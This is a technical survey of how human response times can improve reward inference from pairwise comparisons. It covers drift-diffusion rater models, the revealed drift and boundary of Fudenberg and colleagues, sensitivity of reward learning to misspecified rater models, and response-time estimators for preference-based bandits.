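Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which the usual assumption of symmetric noise leads to the wrong answer. A person chooses between a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20 and a certain payment of 1, and their attitude to risk varies from day to day. They choose the lottery only 40% of the time, but on average it is worth slightly more to them (by 0.05) because they value it highly on the days when they are most willing to take risks. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that they prefer the certain payment. An analyst who used response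 times instead would see that most of the fastest choices were for the lottery, but most choices overall were for the certain payment. The condition would then fail in both directions, and the analyst would draw no conclusion.

If the noise is symmetric, the condition always identifies the preferred option, so someone who assumes the Bradley-Terry model loses nothing by using it. The condition also holds for data from a diffusion model with symmetric boundaries, whether constant or falling, because the better option is the more likely choice at every decision time. In Clithero's snack data, just over 60% of the pairs on which people's choices varied revealed a preference.

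The condition can mislead when the rater is biased towards one response. For example, a diffusion rater with a = 1 might start with evidence at 0.5, closer to the boundary for the output shown first. If that output is worse by 0.5, the rater still picks it 54% of the time, and picks it sooner than the other. It stays ahead at every response time, so the condition wrongly identifies it as the better output. This happens because response time here depends on which output the rater picks as well as on the strength of the preference. Showing each pair equally often in both orders would remove this particular error.

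If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that the rater has never compared. Suppose the rater picks output C over A 80% of the time and over B 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model implies that B is better than A, because B is closer to C, but it assumes that the noise is the same in both comparisons. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoid this assumption by using the time by which the rater has made a fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of C, where p is the probability of picking C. This time is the 25th percentile of response times for choices of C over A, and the 67th for choices of C over B.

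These percentiles come from the symmetry of the noise. If the average difference is m, D is above 2m exactly as often as it is below zero, which is 1 − p of the time. Answers with D above 2m are the fastest (1 − p)/p of all choices of C, so the response time at that percentile is the time at D = 2m. A longer time means a smaller m. If the 25th percentile for A is 3 seconds and the 67th for B is 2 seconds, A is closer to C than B is, and therefore better than B. If the noise also has the same distribution in every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can calculate the probability that the rater would pick A over B.

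### How much depends on the chronometric function

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024; last revised June 2026) extended this approach. Its theorem shows which facts about D an analyst can establish with a given amount of knowledge about the chronometric function. An analyst who knows the function exactly can recover the whole distribution of D, and one who knows less can still establish facts that don't depend on the missing details.

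To apply the theorem, the analyst picks any plausible chronometric function, for example a response time of 1/|D|, and uses it to turn each answer into a value of D. Picking the first option after 2 seconds becomes +0.5, and picking the second after 4 seconds becomes −0.25. If the property of interest holds for these values, and would still hold after any stretching of the scale that leads to another plausible function, it also holds for the true distribution.

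Such stretching can make a positive average negative by enlarging the big values more than the small ones. But if, for every s, D is above +s at least as often as it is below −s, this remains true when the analyst stretches the positive and negative sides equally. The condition of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues follows as a special case.

The theorem also covers functions that differ between the two options. Suppose that, for equally strong preferences, a rater takes 2 seconds to choose the first option and 1.5 seconds to choose the second. The analyst then compares the number of first-option choices at 2 seconds with the number of second-option choices at 1.5 seconds. If the size of the asymmetry is unknown, the analyst can repeat the test for several plausible values and accept a preference only if it passes for all of them.

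Another result in the paper could help to compare preference strengths, although Benkert and colleagues illustrate it with happiness surveys. Suppose that, at every moment, the share of all answers that have already gone to the first option is larger for pair 1 than for pair 2, and the share that have gone to the second option is smaller. The average reward difference is then greater in pair 1. This inference requires the same chronometric function for both pairs, so it would fail if one pair took much longer to read.

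People also differ in how quickly they respond in general. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each response time by the time the same person takes to answer a simple question, such as one about their age. Random delays remain, but they preserve some properties of D, including the one the preference condition relies on, if they are independent of D.

Researchers have used the original condition to separate noise from real inconsistency. Benkert and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Fehr found that a sizeable fraction of the choices that violated stochastic transitivity revealed intransitive preferences. No reward function could represent those preferences.

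### Revealed drift and revealed boundary

Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, make the stronger assumption that a diffusion process produced the data, but let the boundary a(t) change over time in almost any way. Unlimited answers to one pair then determine the drift and the whole boundary, as long as the drift isn't zero.

Let p(t) be the probability of picking the first option among answers given at time t. In the diffusion model, the log-odds at that time are 2v a(t), so

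a(t) = log(p(t)/(1 − p(t))) / (2v)

This gives the boundary once v is known. To find v, recall that the average final evidence equals vE[T]. At time t the evidence is +a(t) with probability p(t) and −a(t) otherwise, so its average is a(t)(2p(t) − 1). Therefore

vE[T] = E[a(T)(2p(T) − 1)]

Now define the choice imbalance at time t as

I(t) = (2p(t) − 1) log(p(t)/(1 − p(t)))

which is zero when choices are evenly split and grows as they become more one-sided. Substituting the formula for a(t) into the previous equation gives

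v = √( E[I(T)] / (2E[T]) )

Fudenberg and colleagues call this the revealed drift, and the corresponding a(t) the revealed boundary. The formula gives the size of the drift, and the option chosen more often gives its direction. The formula formalizes the idea that a strong preference produces choices that are both one-sided and fast.

With a constant boundary, p(t) doesn't change over time. The imbalance is then 2av tanh(av), and the mean decision time is (a/v) tanh(av). Dividing the imbalance by twice the mean decision time gives v², as expected.

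Suppose instead that half the answers come around t = 0.5, with 88% of them for the first option, and half around t = 2, with 73% for the first option. The imbalances are 1.52 and 0.46, with an average of 0.99, and the mean time is 1.25. The revealed drift is √(0.99/2.5) = 0.63, and the revealed boundary falls from 1.59 to 0.79.

These formulas produce a drift and a boundary for almost any data, so getting an answer doesn't confirm the model. The data fit the model only if the observed decision times have the distribution that a diffusion process with the revealed drift and boundary predicts. A test that used only the average choice and the average decision time wouldn't detect a mismatch, because a constant boundary can always match both averages.

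For a set of options to have rewards, the results for different pairs must also agree. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, when no drift is zero, a single reward function and a single boundary can explain the data if and only if four conditions hold:

1. The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
2. Each pair has the distribution of decision times that its revealed drift and boundary predict.
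3. The revealed boundary is the same for every pair.
4. The revealed drifts add up, so that v(A, B) + v(B, C) = v(A, C).

For example, if A beats B with a drift of 0.5 and B beats C with a drift of 1.5, A must beat C with a drift of 2. Circular preferences violate this condition.

The Bradley-Terry model similarly requires log-odds to add up, but log-odds depend on both preference and caution. Suppose the rater's boundary is 2 for the first of these pairs and 1 for the others. The log-odds are 2 for A over B and 3 for B over C, but 4 rather than 5 for A over C, so no Bradley-Terry rewards fit. The drifts still add up, and only the third condition fails. A learner could infer from response times that the rater's caution varied and that the preferences were consistent.

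### Testing the model on finite data

Fudenberg and colleagues turn the theorem into a statistical test for a single pair. They estimate p(t) by regressing the choices on flexible functions of time, then put the estimate into the formulas for the drift and the boundary. They simulate many decision times from the resulting model, count how many fall into each of several time intervals, and use a chi-squared test to compare these counts with the observed counts. The test compares only decision times because the revealed boundary reproduces the estimated p(t) exactly.

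They tried the test only on simulated data. In one set of simulations, a diffusion process with v = 0.5 and a = 1 produced 1,000 answers at a time. In another, the answers came from a rival process in which each option triggers a choice at random at a constant rate, with the same average choice and mean time. At the 5% level, the test rejected the diffusion model this often:

| Assumed form of p(t) | Data from the diffusion model | Data from the rival process |
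|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.8% | 100% |
| Straight line | 6.0% | 98% |
| One change of slope | 6.0% | 70% |
| Two changes of slope | 10.6% | 28% |

A good test would have 5% in the middle column and 100% in the last. Allowing a more flexible boundary makes the test worse on both measures, even with 1,000 answers. With 250 answers and two changes of slope, the test wrongly rejects the diffusion model 17% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that restricting the boundary, for example by requiring it to move in only one direction, might help.

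They also name two gaps in the theory. When the drift is zero, choices are evenly split at every moment and contain no information about the boundary. That leaves only decision times, and whether they determine a unique boundary is an open problem. The statistical test is also invalid when the drift is zero, so they recommend first checking that the estimated drift is clearly different from zero. In reward learning, this check would exclude pairs of outputs that the rater likes about equally.

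The other gap concerns non-decision time, t0. The theorems can accommodate a constant t0 if the boundary is infinite until t0 has passed, though the conditions for the statistical test don't allow this. If t0 varies at random, Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that one cannot separate it from the decision time without restricting the shape of the boundary. Ignoring non-decision time can greatly distort the estimated drifts. If raters with a = 1 spend 5 units of time reading before they start to decide, true drifts of 2 and 4 appear as 0.59 and 0.87, so the second preference looks about one and a half times as strong as the first instead of twice.

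### One answer per pair

All these methods need many choices between the same two options. The preference condition of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compares whole distributions of response times, and the revealed boundary requires a choice probability at each response time. A typical dataset for training a reward model has one choice per pair and at most one response time.

Collecting answers from many raters would provide the distributions, but it would mix differences between people with noise within each person, which changes what the data can identify. A developer could instead pool different pairs, as reward models already do with choices, by assuming that one reward function determines all the drifts and that raters use the same boundary throughout. The third and fourth conditions of Fudenberg and colleagues then become assumptions. The developer cannot check them by estimating a drift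 and a boundary for each pair separately, because each pair has only one answer.

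## How a wrong rater model distorts the inferred reward, 2021 to 2023

A developer who pools answers to different pairs has to rely on a rater model, and no model describes people exactly. In the early 2020s, several researchers studied how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. Most of them worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations (such as the route a person takes through a maze) rather than from comparisons. None of them considered response times, but their results also apply to raters who decide by a diffusion process, and for such raters one can calculate the errors exactly.

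### Small errors in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. Let r* be the person's true reward parameters, and r̂ the parameters that best fit the data under the assumed model. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the action's true probability to its probability under the assumed model. It is zero if the model is correct.

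Their instability theorem gives a pessimistic answer. Take any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any finite set of recorded actions and any ε > 0. Then there is a possible person whose behaviour has a divergence from the model of less than ε in every situation, and for whom every recorded action was the likeliest one, but for whom

‖r̂ − r*‖² > ½ × the largest squared distance between any two allowed sets of parameters

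In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn the most reward if the reward parameter is near 1, and low numbers do if it is near 0. The learner sees the person pick 1 once and infers that the parameter is near 1. The parameter is actually near 0, but the person has an extreme bias toward numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks from it, so the learner's model of the person is almost right, even though 1 is still the most likely single number.

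A rater who compares two outputs has only two possible actions, so such a spike cannot occur. If the divergence is below 0.0002, for example, the true and assumed choice probabilities differ by at most one percentage point.

The stability theorem of Hong and colleagues is more encouraging. It gives the bound

E‖r̂ − r*‖² ≤ (2/κ) E[KL]

where the average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations the person meets. The theorem requires strong log-concavity: the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards by at least κ everywhere. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action likelier again. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple task can violate this. In a small grid, moving up was best when the parameter was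 below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

With unlimited data, the learner's average loss at any reward r is a fixed minimum plus the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions for r. At r*, this divergence is the model error. The loss at r̂ can't be below the fixed minimum, so the loss at r* exceeds it by at most the model error. Because r̂ minimises the loss and the loss curves upwards by at least κ, the loss at r* also exceeds the loss at r̂ by at least κ/2 times the squared distance between r̂ and r*. Combining these two limits gives the bound.

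For two outputs under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted choice probability. If reward gaps must lie between −1 and 1, κ is 0.197. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 and the rater's boundary is 1. The log-odds are then 1, so the learner infers a gap of 1. The divergence is 0.026, which limits the squared error to at most 0.27, and the actual value is 0.25. The guarantee weakens quickly as larger gaps become possible. The factor 2/κ is about 10 if gaps can reach 1, 113 if they can reach 4, and 811 if they can reach 6.

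The two theorems are compatible because they concern different datasets and different people. The instability theorem uses a single dataset and a hypothetical person constructed for it, who would almost never produce that dataset. The stability theorem averages over the datasets that a person would actually produce. Log-concavity also excludes the hypothetical person, whose behaviour changes abruptly when the reward parameter reaches its true value.

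Hong and colleagues then tested the relationship in simulations. In grid worlds with a goal, lava and a less rewarding stopping point, some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and others cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines and others had not finished learning to play. The error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

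For a more realistic test, the experimenters recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The learner was given a series of player models, from near-perfect play to an exact copy of the imitating program, and it inferred the reward more accurately as the models got closer to that program. These experiments support the optimistic theorem, but each had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model for text has to weigh many qualities, so there are more ways for the inferred reward to be wrong.

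### Errors of scale and errors of order

The squared distance between rewards is not always a good measure of harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that multiplying a reward function by a large positive number moves it a long way without changing any ranking, while a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank everything in opposite orders. An error of scale, which multiplies every reward gap by the same positive number, doesn't change which option is best, but an error of order puts a worse option above a better one.

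*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that a learner using the Boltzmann-rational model is still guaranteed to rank all courses of action correctly if its only error is the value of β. No other error in the model has this guarantee. The person's true β may depend on their reward function, but it must be the same in every choice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in that case the inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed β, provided the result stays within any limit the learner places on the size of rewards.

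Skalse and Abate also prove a weaker guarantee that covers many more people. A Boltzmann-rational learner still finds the best course of action if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. This result assumes that the learner sees how often the person picks each action out of all the available ones. If the learner sees only comparisons between two options, it can get the ranking wrong even if the rater favours the better option in every pair.

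A more pessimistic theorem in their 2024 paper shows that if the measure of error in the inferred reward ignores scale, no continuous model of behaviour protects the learner against small errors in that model. Two people who are almost indifferent between all courses of action, but lean in opposite directions, behave almost identically, so a slight error in the model can make the learner confuse their reward functions. This mistake counts as the largest possible error, although it does little harm to someone who is almost indifferent. For a developer, reversing a preference between clearly different options is more serious.

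A learner that infers the rater model and the reward from the same data, and prefers the simplest combination of the two, will always find some degenerate combinations that fit the data but get the reward wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites this impossibility result from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018).

### Simulated irrational people

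Even if a wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred reward, it can make the learner far too confident when there is little data and a limited range of possible rewards. Suppose the first output is either better than the second by 1 or worse by 1, and the learner assigns each possibility a probability of 50%. A rater with β = 1 picks the better output 73% of the time. After one answer, a learner that assumes β = 5 assigns a probability of 99.3% to the rater having picked the better output. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth) is 1.35, compared with 0.69 if it had ignored the answer. A learner that assumes β = 0.2 has an average loss of 0.65, not much above the 0.58 of a learner that uses the true β.

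In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with one of eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept to its prior beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to consider. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality then wrongly concludes that the two rewards are nearly the same size.

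Learners that knew the type of irrationality but not its degree could often avoid this, and in many cases did much better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality. With the correct model, a learner could infer more from irrational people than from rational ones. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, the learner's loss was 0.69 for a driver who planned three steps ahead and 1.383 for one who planned seven, compared with 1.386 for a pure guess. The seven-step driver behaved in much the same way under all four reward functions, so the learner could barely tell them apart. Hesitation can be informative for a similar reason, since a perfectly rational rater would answer every question at once and the response times would reveal nothing about the reward.

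Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied the assumed rationality level, β. They asked people to pursue a known reward, estimated β from their mistakes, and then used this estimate to infer unknown rewards. In simulations, a fitted β worked much better than the default of 1 when people were very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the probability that the model gives to a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A fitted β also partly compensated for some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not for optimism.

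In a study of seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which a slippery control system had made difficult. It made little difference with comparisons, because people hardly ever made mistakes when comparing routes through a grid with a known reward. Such routes are much easier to judge than two long answers to a question. For a diffusion rater, this kind of calibration estimates 2a, which is useful only if the rater is equally careful in the calibration task and the real one.

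Learners can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging kept the shopper from noticing a better offer. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers high prices. In their simulations, the damage ranged from none on average to very severe. In the worst cases, the person had not considered the best option and chose the worst of all the options in the robot's model, so the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

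### A rater whose caution changes

Suppose the rater decides by a diffusion process and the learner fits a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. If the boundary a is the same for every pair, the learner multiplies every reward gap by 2a, which changes only the scale of the rewards. This error matters only when the developer weighs the reward against something else, such as the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point. If raters become twice as cautious, so that a doubles, the inferred rewards also double, and the chatbot moves as far from its starting point as it would with half the penalty.

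Unequal caution can cause errors of order. Suppose a rater compares several outputs with the same output C, but is careful at the start of a shift (a = 2) and less so at the end (a = 1). The table shows what a learner would infer from unlimited answers to each pair, if the decision times are known:

| Output compared with C | True gap | Boundary a | Log-odds | E[c]/E[T] | Revealed drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
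| A | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| D | 1.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| E | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The log-odds rank A above B, although B is better, because raters choose more consistently when they are careful. A Bradley-Terry model makes the same error. The ratio of average choice to average decision time ranks E above D, although D is better, because careful choices also take longer. The log-odds multiply each gap by 2a, where a is the boundary, while the ratio divides the gap by a. Either measure gets the order wrong when the boundaries differ by a larger factor than the gaps and the difference in caution favors the worse output.

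The revealed drift gets both orders right, because it combines the two measures and a cancels out.

More choices of the same kind would not correct the Bradley-Terry ranking. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves this for a more general model in which β depends on how much attention the rater pays to each pair. Unless β is the same for every pair, the log-odds of choosing A over B and B over C generally do not sum to the log-odds of choosing A over C, so no Bradley-Terry rewards fit them.

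Xing's example has three options, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In one version, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. The majority is right in every pair. But if the learner sees each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first. B gets too much credit for being chosen so consistently over C, the one pair the rater examined closely. In a diffusion model, these log-odds correspond to boundaries of 0.2, 0.1 and 1. The revealed drifts would be 1, 2 and 1, so the drift for A over C correctly equals the sum of the other two.

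Xing recommends recording response times to tell a close comparison from one in which the rater missed a large difference. In a diffusion model, this works if inattention lowers the boundary, because the rater then answers quickly as well as inconsistently. But a rater may read both answers patiently and still miss a subtle error in one of them. The drift is then close to zero, and both the choices and the response times look the same as for two equally good answers.

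*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in two groups, where the log-odds of the choices favour one group overall but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are higher on average for the other. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), pooling raters with different preferences also causes ranking errors, because the fitted ranking then follows the Borda rule, which counts wins, rather than the average reward.

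Some researchers let β vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes it depend on the rater's characteristics and allows negative values for raters who tend to pick the worse response. Horter and colleagues vary it from one comparison to the next, so that choices which probably reflect a bias count for less. If two raters judge the same outputs by the same rewards, their choices can show which rater is more consistent. But choices alone can't distinguish carelessness from a mild preference on a given pair, so a β for each pair has to come from some other source.

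### Non-decision time, variable drift and starting point

Response times bring errors of their own. Suppose that a rater with a = 1 has true gaps of 0.5 and 4 in two pairs, with time in seconds. The table shows how large these gaps appear when the learner knows the boundary but ignores one feature of the rater:

| What the learner ignores | Half the log-odds | E[c]/E[T] | Revealed drift |
|---|---|---|---|
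| Nothing | 0.50 and 4.00 | 0.50 and 4.00 | 0.50 and 4.00 |
| Half a second of non-decision time | 0.50 and 4.00 | 0.32 and 1.33 | 0.40 and 2.31 |
| Drift that varies (η = 1) | 0.30 and 3.03 | 0.37 and 3.72 | 0.34 and 3.36 |
| Starting point of +0.5 or −0.5, equally often | 0.37 and 2.34 | 0.50 and 4.00 | 0.43 and 3.06 |

Half a second of non-decision time shrinks the ratio between the two preferences from 8 to about 4 if the learner uses E[c]/E[T]. The strong preference is underestimated most because its decision takes only a quarter of a second, so most of the measured time is non-decision time. The revealed drift is less sensitive because it also uses the choices, but it still shrinks the ratio to 5.7. Subtracting too much non-decision time is worse. If the learner overestimates it by 0.2 seconds, E[c]/E[T] gives 0.64 for the weak preference and 20 for the strong one.

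Variable drift stretches the ratio instead, as it does for choices alone, and response times don't help because the variation affects them too.

If the starting point varies symmetrically, the strong preference looks too weak when inferred from the choices, but E[c]/E[T] remains exact. The evidence still starts at zero on average, so the average distance it travels is still a times the average choice. The more robust revealed drift is therefore not always the most accurate of the three.

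So far, these errors preserve the order of preference strengths but distort their relative sizes, which matters for risky decisions. Suppose the rewards of three outcomes are 0, 2 and 4, and the learner infers them from comparisons with the worst one, using half the log-odds. A sure reward of 2 is worth exactly as much as an equal chance of 0 or 4. But if the drift varies, the estimates are 1.31 for the sure reward and 1.52 for the gamble, so the gamble looks better. If the starting point varies, they are 1.30 and 1.17, so the sure reward looks better.

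The learner can rank outputs in the wrong order when it measures one difference directly and another through a chain of smaller comparisons. Suppose the starting point varies as in the table. Output A is better than C by 4.2, and the two are compared directly. B is better than D by 2, and D is better than C by 2, so B is better than C by 4. The log-odds are 4.89 for A over C and 2.61 for each step of the chain. A Bradley-Terry model would add the two steps and place B 5.22 above C, but A only 4.89 above C, although A is better than B.

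Ordering errors arise more directly from features that differ between pairs, such as reading time. Suppose one pair has a gap of 2 and long answers that take 5 seconds to read, and another has a gap of 1 and takes half a second to read. If the learner doesn't subtract the reading time, E[c]/E[T] is 0.18 for the long pair and 0.60 for the short one. The revealed drift is also in the wrong order, at 0.59 and 0.78. The choices alone would have given the right order, so using response times carelessly can be worse than ignoring them.

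All three measures can rank preferences wrongly when drift varies more in some comparisons than in others. Suppose that a rater with a = 1 skims some long answers and studies others, so that for a gap of 2 the drift varies with η = 1. For a pair of short answers with a gap of 1.7, the drift is steady. All three measures correctly give 1.7 for the short answers. For the long ones, half the log-odds gives 1.31, the ratio gives 1.64, and the revealed drift, calculated with a constant boundary, gives 1.46, so every measure wrongly makes the preference between the short answers look stronger.

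A fixed bias in the starting point does even more damage if the order of presentation isn't random. Suppose the evidence always starts at 0.5, on the side of the output shown first. A is better than C by 0.5 and always appears first, while B is better than C by 1 and always appears second. Half the log-odds give 1.09 for A and 0.30 for B, and the revealed drift gives 1.21 and 0.33, so both wrongly rank A above B. If the developer randomises the order, half the log-odds become 0.37 for A and 0.71 for B, which ranks them correctly. Randomising turns the fixed starting point into a variable one but doesn't remove the bias.

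### Signs of the problem in real choices

Xing searched votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, for choices that no set of rewards can explain. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds of one model beating another (weighted by the number of votes) was cyclic, meaning that no scores for the models could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a value as high as 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

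The departure from the Bradley-Terry model was small. The best scores lost only about 0.003 bits per vote, and part of that was sampling noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the evidence for a departure was weaker (p = 0.06). The cause is also uncertain, because the votes came from many people and prompts, and differences in taste could produce the same pattern as differences in attention. Each score describes a language model averaged over prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the Bradley-Terry model fits individual answers.

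People differed much more in another dataset Xing analysed, from the line-judging experiments of Tavares and colleagues, in which the experimenters knew the right answers. For the same difference between lines, the log-odds were six times as high for the most consistent of the 25 participants as for the least consistent. A learner with a single β would treat all 25 as equally reliable.

Average response times in this task fell from 2.2 seconds when the lines were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which line was closer and almost none about the size of the difference, while a single response time gave 0.035 bits about the size. A learner could therefore use response times to infer the strength of a preference, but would have to combine many of them.

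## Response times in interactive preference learning, 2024

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues combined many response times by assuming that a single reward function produced all of them. Their learner also chose which pairs to show, so that it could use the person's time where it helped most. As far as they knew, theirs was the first work to use response times in this kind of interactive learning.

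The motivating example is an online shop that recommends one product at a time, which the user buys or skips. Most users skip almost everything, so their choices barely distinguish a product they mildly dislike from one they hate, but they tend to skip the hated one faster. The shop could ask for ratings, but that would complicate the interface and demand more of the user, whereas recording response times takes no extra effort.

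### Finding the best option on a fixed budget

The learner has a list of options and a fixed budget of a person's time to find the option with the highest reward. It repeatedly shows the person a pair of options, records the choice and the response time, and subtracts the response time from the budget. When the budget runs out, the learner picks one option. Its error rate is the probability that this option is not the best one. Researchers call this problem best-arm identification, where each option is an "arm", after the levers of slot machines.

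A list of d numbers, called features, describes each option. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights θ₁ to θ_d. If x₁ to x_d are the differences between the features of the two options in a pair, the drift is

v = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

so an answer about one pair also tells the learner something about other pairs with the same features. The person decides by the basic diffusion process, with a boundary a that the learner doesn't know and a non-decision time t0 that it does know. Both are the same for every pair.

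Li and colleagues used an existing method, Generalized Successive Elimination, which works as follows:

1. Divide the budget evenly into phases, holding back a few seconds from each in case the last answer runs over.
2. Decide how often to ask about each pair, so as to make the least certain reward difference between any two surviving options as certain as possible.
3. Draw pairs at random in those proportions until the phase's time is up.
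4. Estimate the weights from the phase's answers.
5. Keep the options with the highest estimated rewards, for example the top half, and start the next phase.

The last survivor is the learner's answer. With 17 options, keeping half each time takes five phases (9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 survivors), while keeping a sixth takes two. Response times matter in step 4 because better estimates make the learner less likely to discard the best option early.

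### From ratios to a regression

The estimator uses the identity v/a = E[c]/E[T]. For each pair, the learner divides the average choice by the average decision time to estimate v/a, which is a weighted sum of the feature differences with weights θ/a. A linear regression of these ratios on the feature differences, with each pair weighted by its number of answers, therefore estimates θ/a. Dividing all the weights by the same number does not change the ranking of the options, so the learner does not need the value of a.

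Suppose snacks have two features, sweetness and crunchiness, and a person answers 20 times about each of three pairs:

| Difference in sweetness | Difference in crunchiness | Chose the first | Average choice | Average decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 18 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 3.1 |

The regression gives weights of 1.9 for sweetness and 1.1 for crunchiness, a compromise between the three ratios.

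The usual alternative is logistic regression on the choices alone, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. It estimates 2aθ, which also ranks the options correctly, giving 3.05 and 2.25 in the example. The third pair's 20 unanimous answers hardly affect these estimates, which would be 2.94 and 2.20 without them. If the person had answered the third pair in 0.25 on average instead of 0.32, the logistic estimates would stay the same, but the weights from the regression on ratios would rise to 2.2 and 1.4.

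The ratio needs several answers per pair, because with only one it is c/T, which becomes very large if the decision is unusually fast. For a rater with a = 1, single-answer ratios average 0.89 when the true gap is 0.5, and 2.93 when it is 2. Datasets for training reward models usually have one answer per pair, so they would need a different estimator, such as the later one by Sawarni and colleagues, which also has tighter guarantees.

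### How much each answer is worth

Li and colleagues compared the two estimators by working out how much they vary when each pair has many answers. For one pair with n answers, the variance of the estimated drift (after removing the factor a or 2a) is

1/(n E[T]) from choices and times

1/(n a² V[c]) from choices alone

where V[c] = 1 − tanh²(av) is the variance of the choice. E[T] and a²V[c] therefore act as weights that measure how much one answer contributes.

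The first formula has a simple explanation. Each decision ends with the evidence at +a or −a, so the net distance the evidence travels over all n decisions is a times the sum of the choices. Dividing this by the total time gives the average speed of the evidence. The noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time and the total time is about n E[T], so the variance of the average speed is about 1/(n E[T]).

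For a = 1, the weights are:

| Reward gap v | Weight from choices alone | Weight from choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.25 |

Response times add almost no information when the options are almost equally good. At a utility gap of 4, however, a learner that uses only choices needs about 190 times as many answers to reach the same precision as one that also uses response times. After 100 answers, the standard error would be 2.7 with choices alone and 0.2 with both.

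The comparison is harder when the learner combines pairs. Logistic regression gives each pair its own choice-only weight, but the regression on ratios gives a noisy ratio from a strong preference the same weight as a precise one from a weak preference. To account for this, the theorem for the regression on ratios assigns every pair the smallest mean decision time in the data. If one pair has a gap of 4, even a pair with no gap gets a weight of 0.25 in the theorem, below its choice-only weight of 1. This gives an upper limit on the variance, whereas the theorem for logistic regression gives the variance itself, so the two theorems alone don't show which estimator is better.

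Sometimes logistic regression really is better. Suppose that in the snack example the person doesn't care about sweetness, and crunchiness has a weight of 4. With n answers to each pair and a = 1, the variances are:

| Estimator | Sweetness | Crunchiness |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on choices | 1.00/n | 370/n |
| Regression on ratios | 1.33/n | 2.3/n |
| Regression on ratios, weighted by time | 0.89/n | 2.2/n |

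The regression on ratios is slightly less precise on sweetness but far more precise on crunchiness. The last row shows a variant that weights each pair by the total time the person spent on it. Its weights are then the mean decision times, which are never smaller than the choice-only weights, so under the diffusion model it does at least as well as logistic regression when there are many answers.

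Li and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the probability of a large error after a finite number of answers to one pair. At a = 1, using response times makes the exponent in the bound grow about 11 times as fast with each answer when the gap is 4, but only slightly more than a quarter as fast when the gap is 0.5. They caution that these rates may reflect their proof methods more than the quality of the estimators.

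### Which pairs to ask about

When a learner sees only choices, questions about nearly equal pairs are more informative, because the answers to other pairs are predictable. Li and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm that asks about such pairs. They name as drawbacks that close pairs take longer to answer and that it isn't known in advance which pairs are close.

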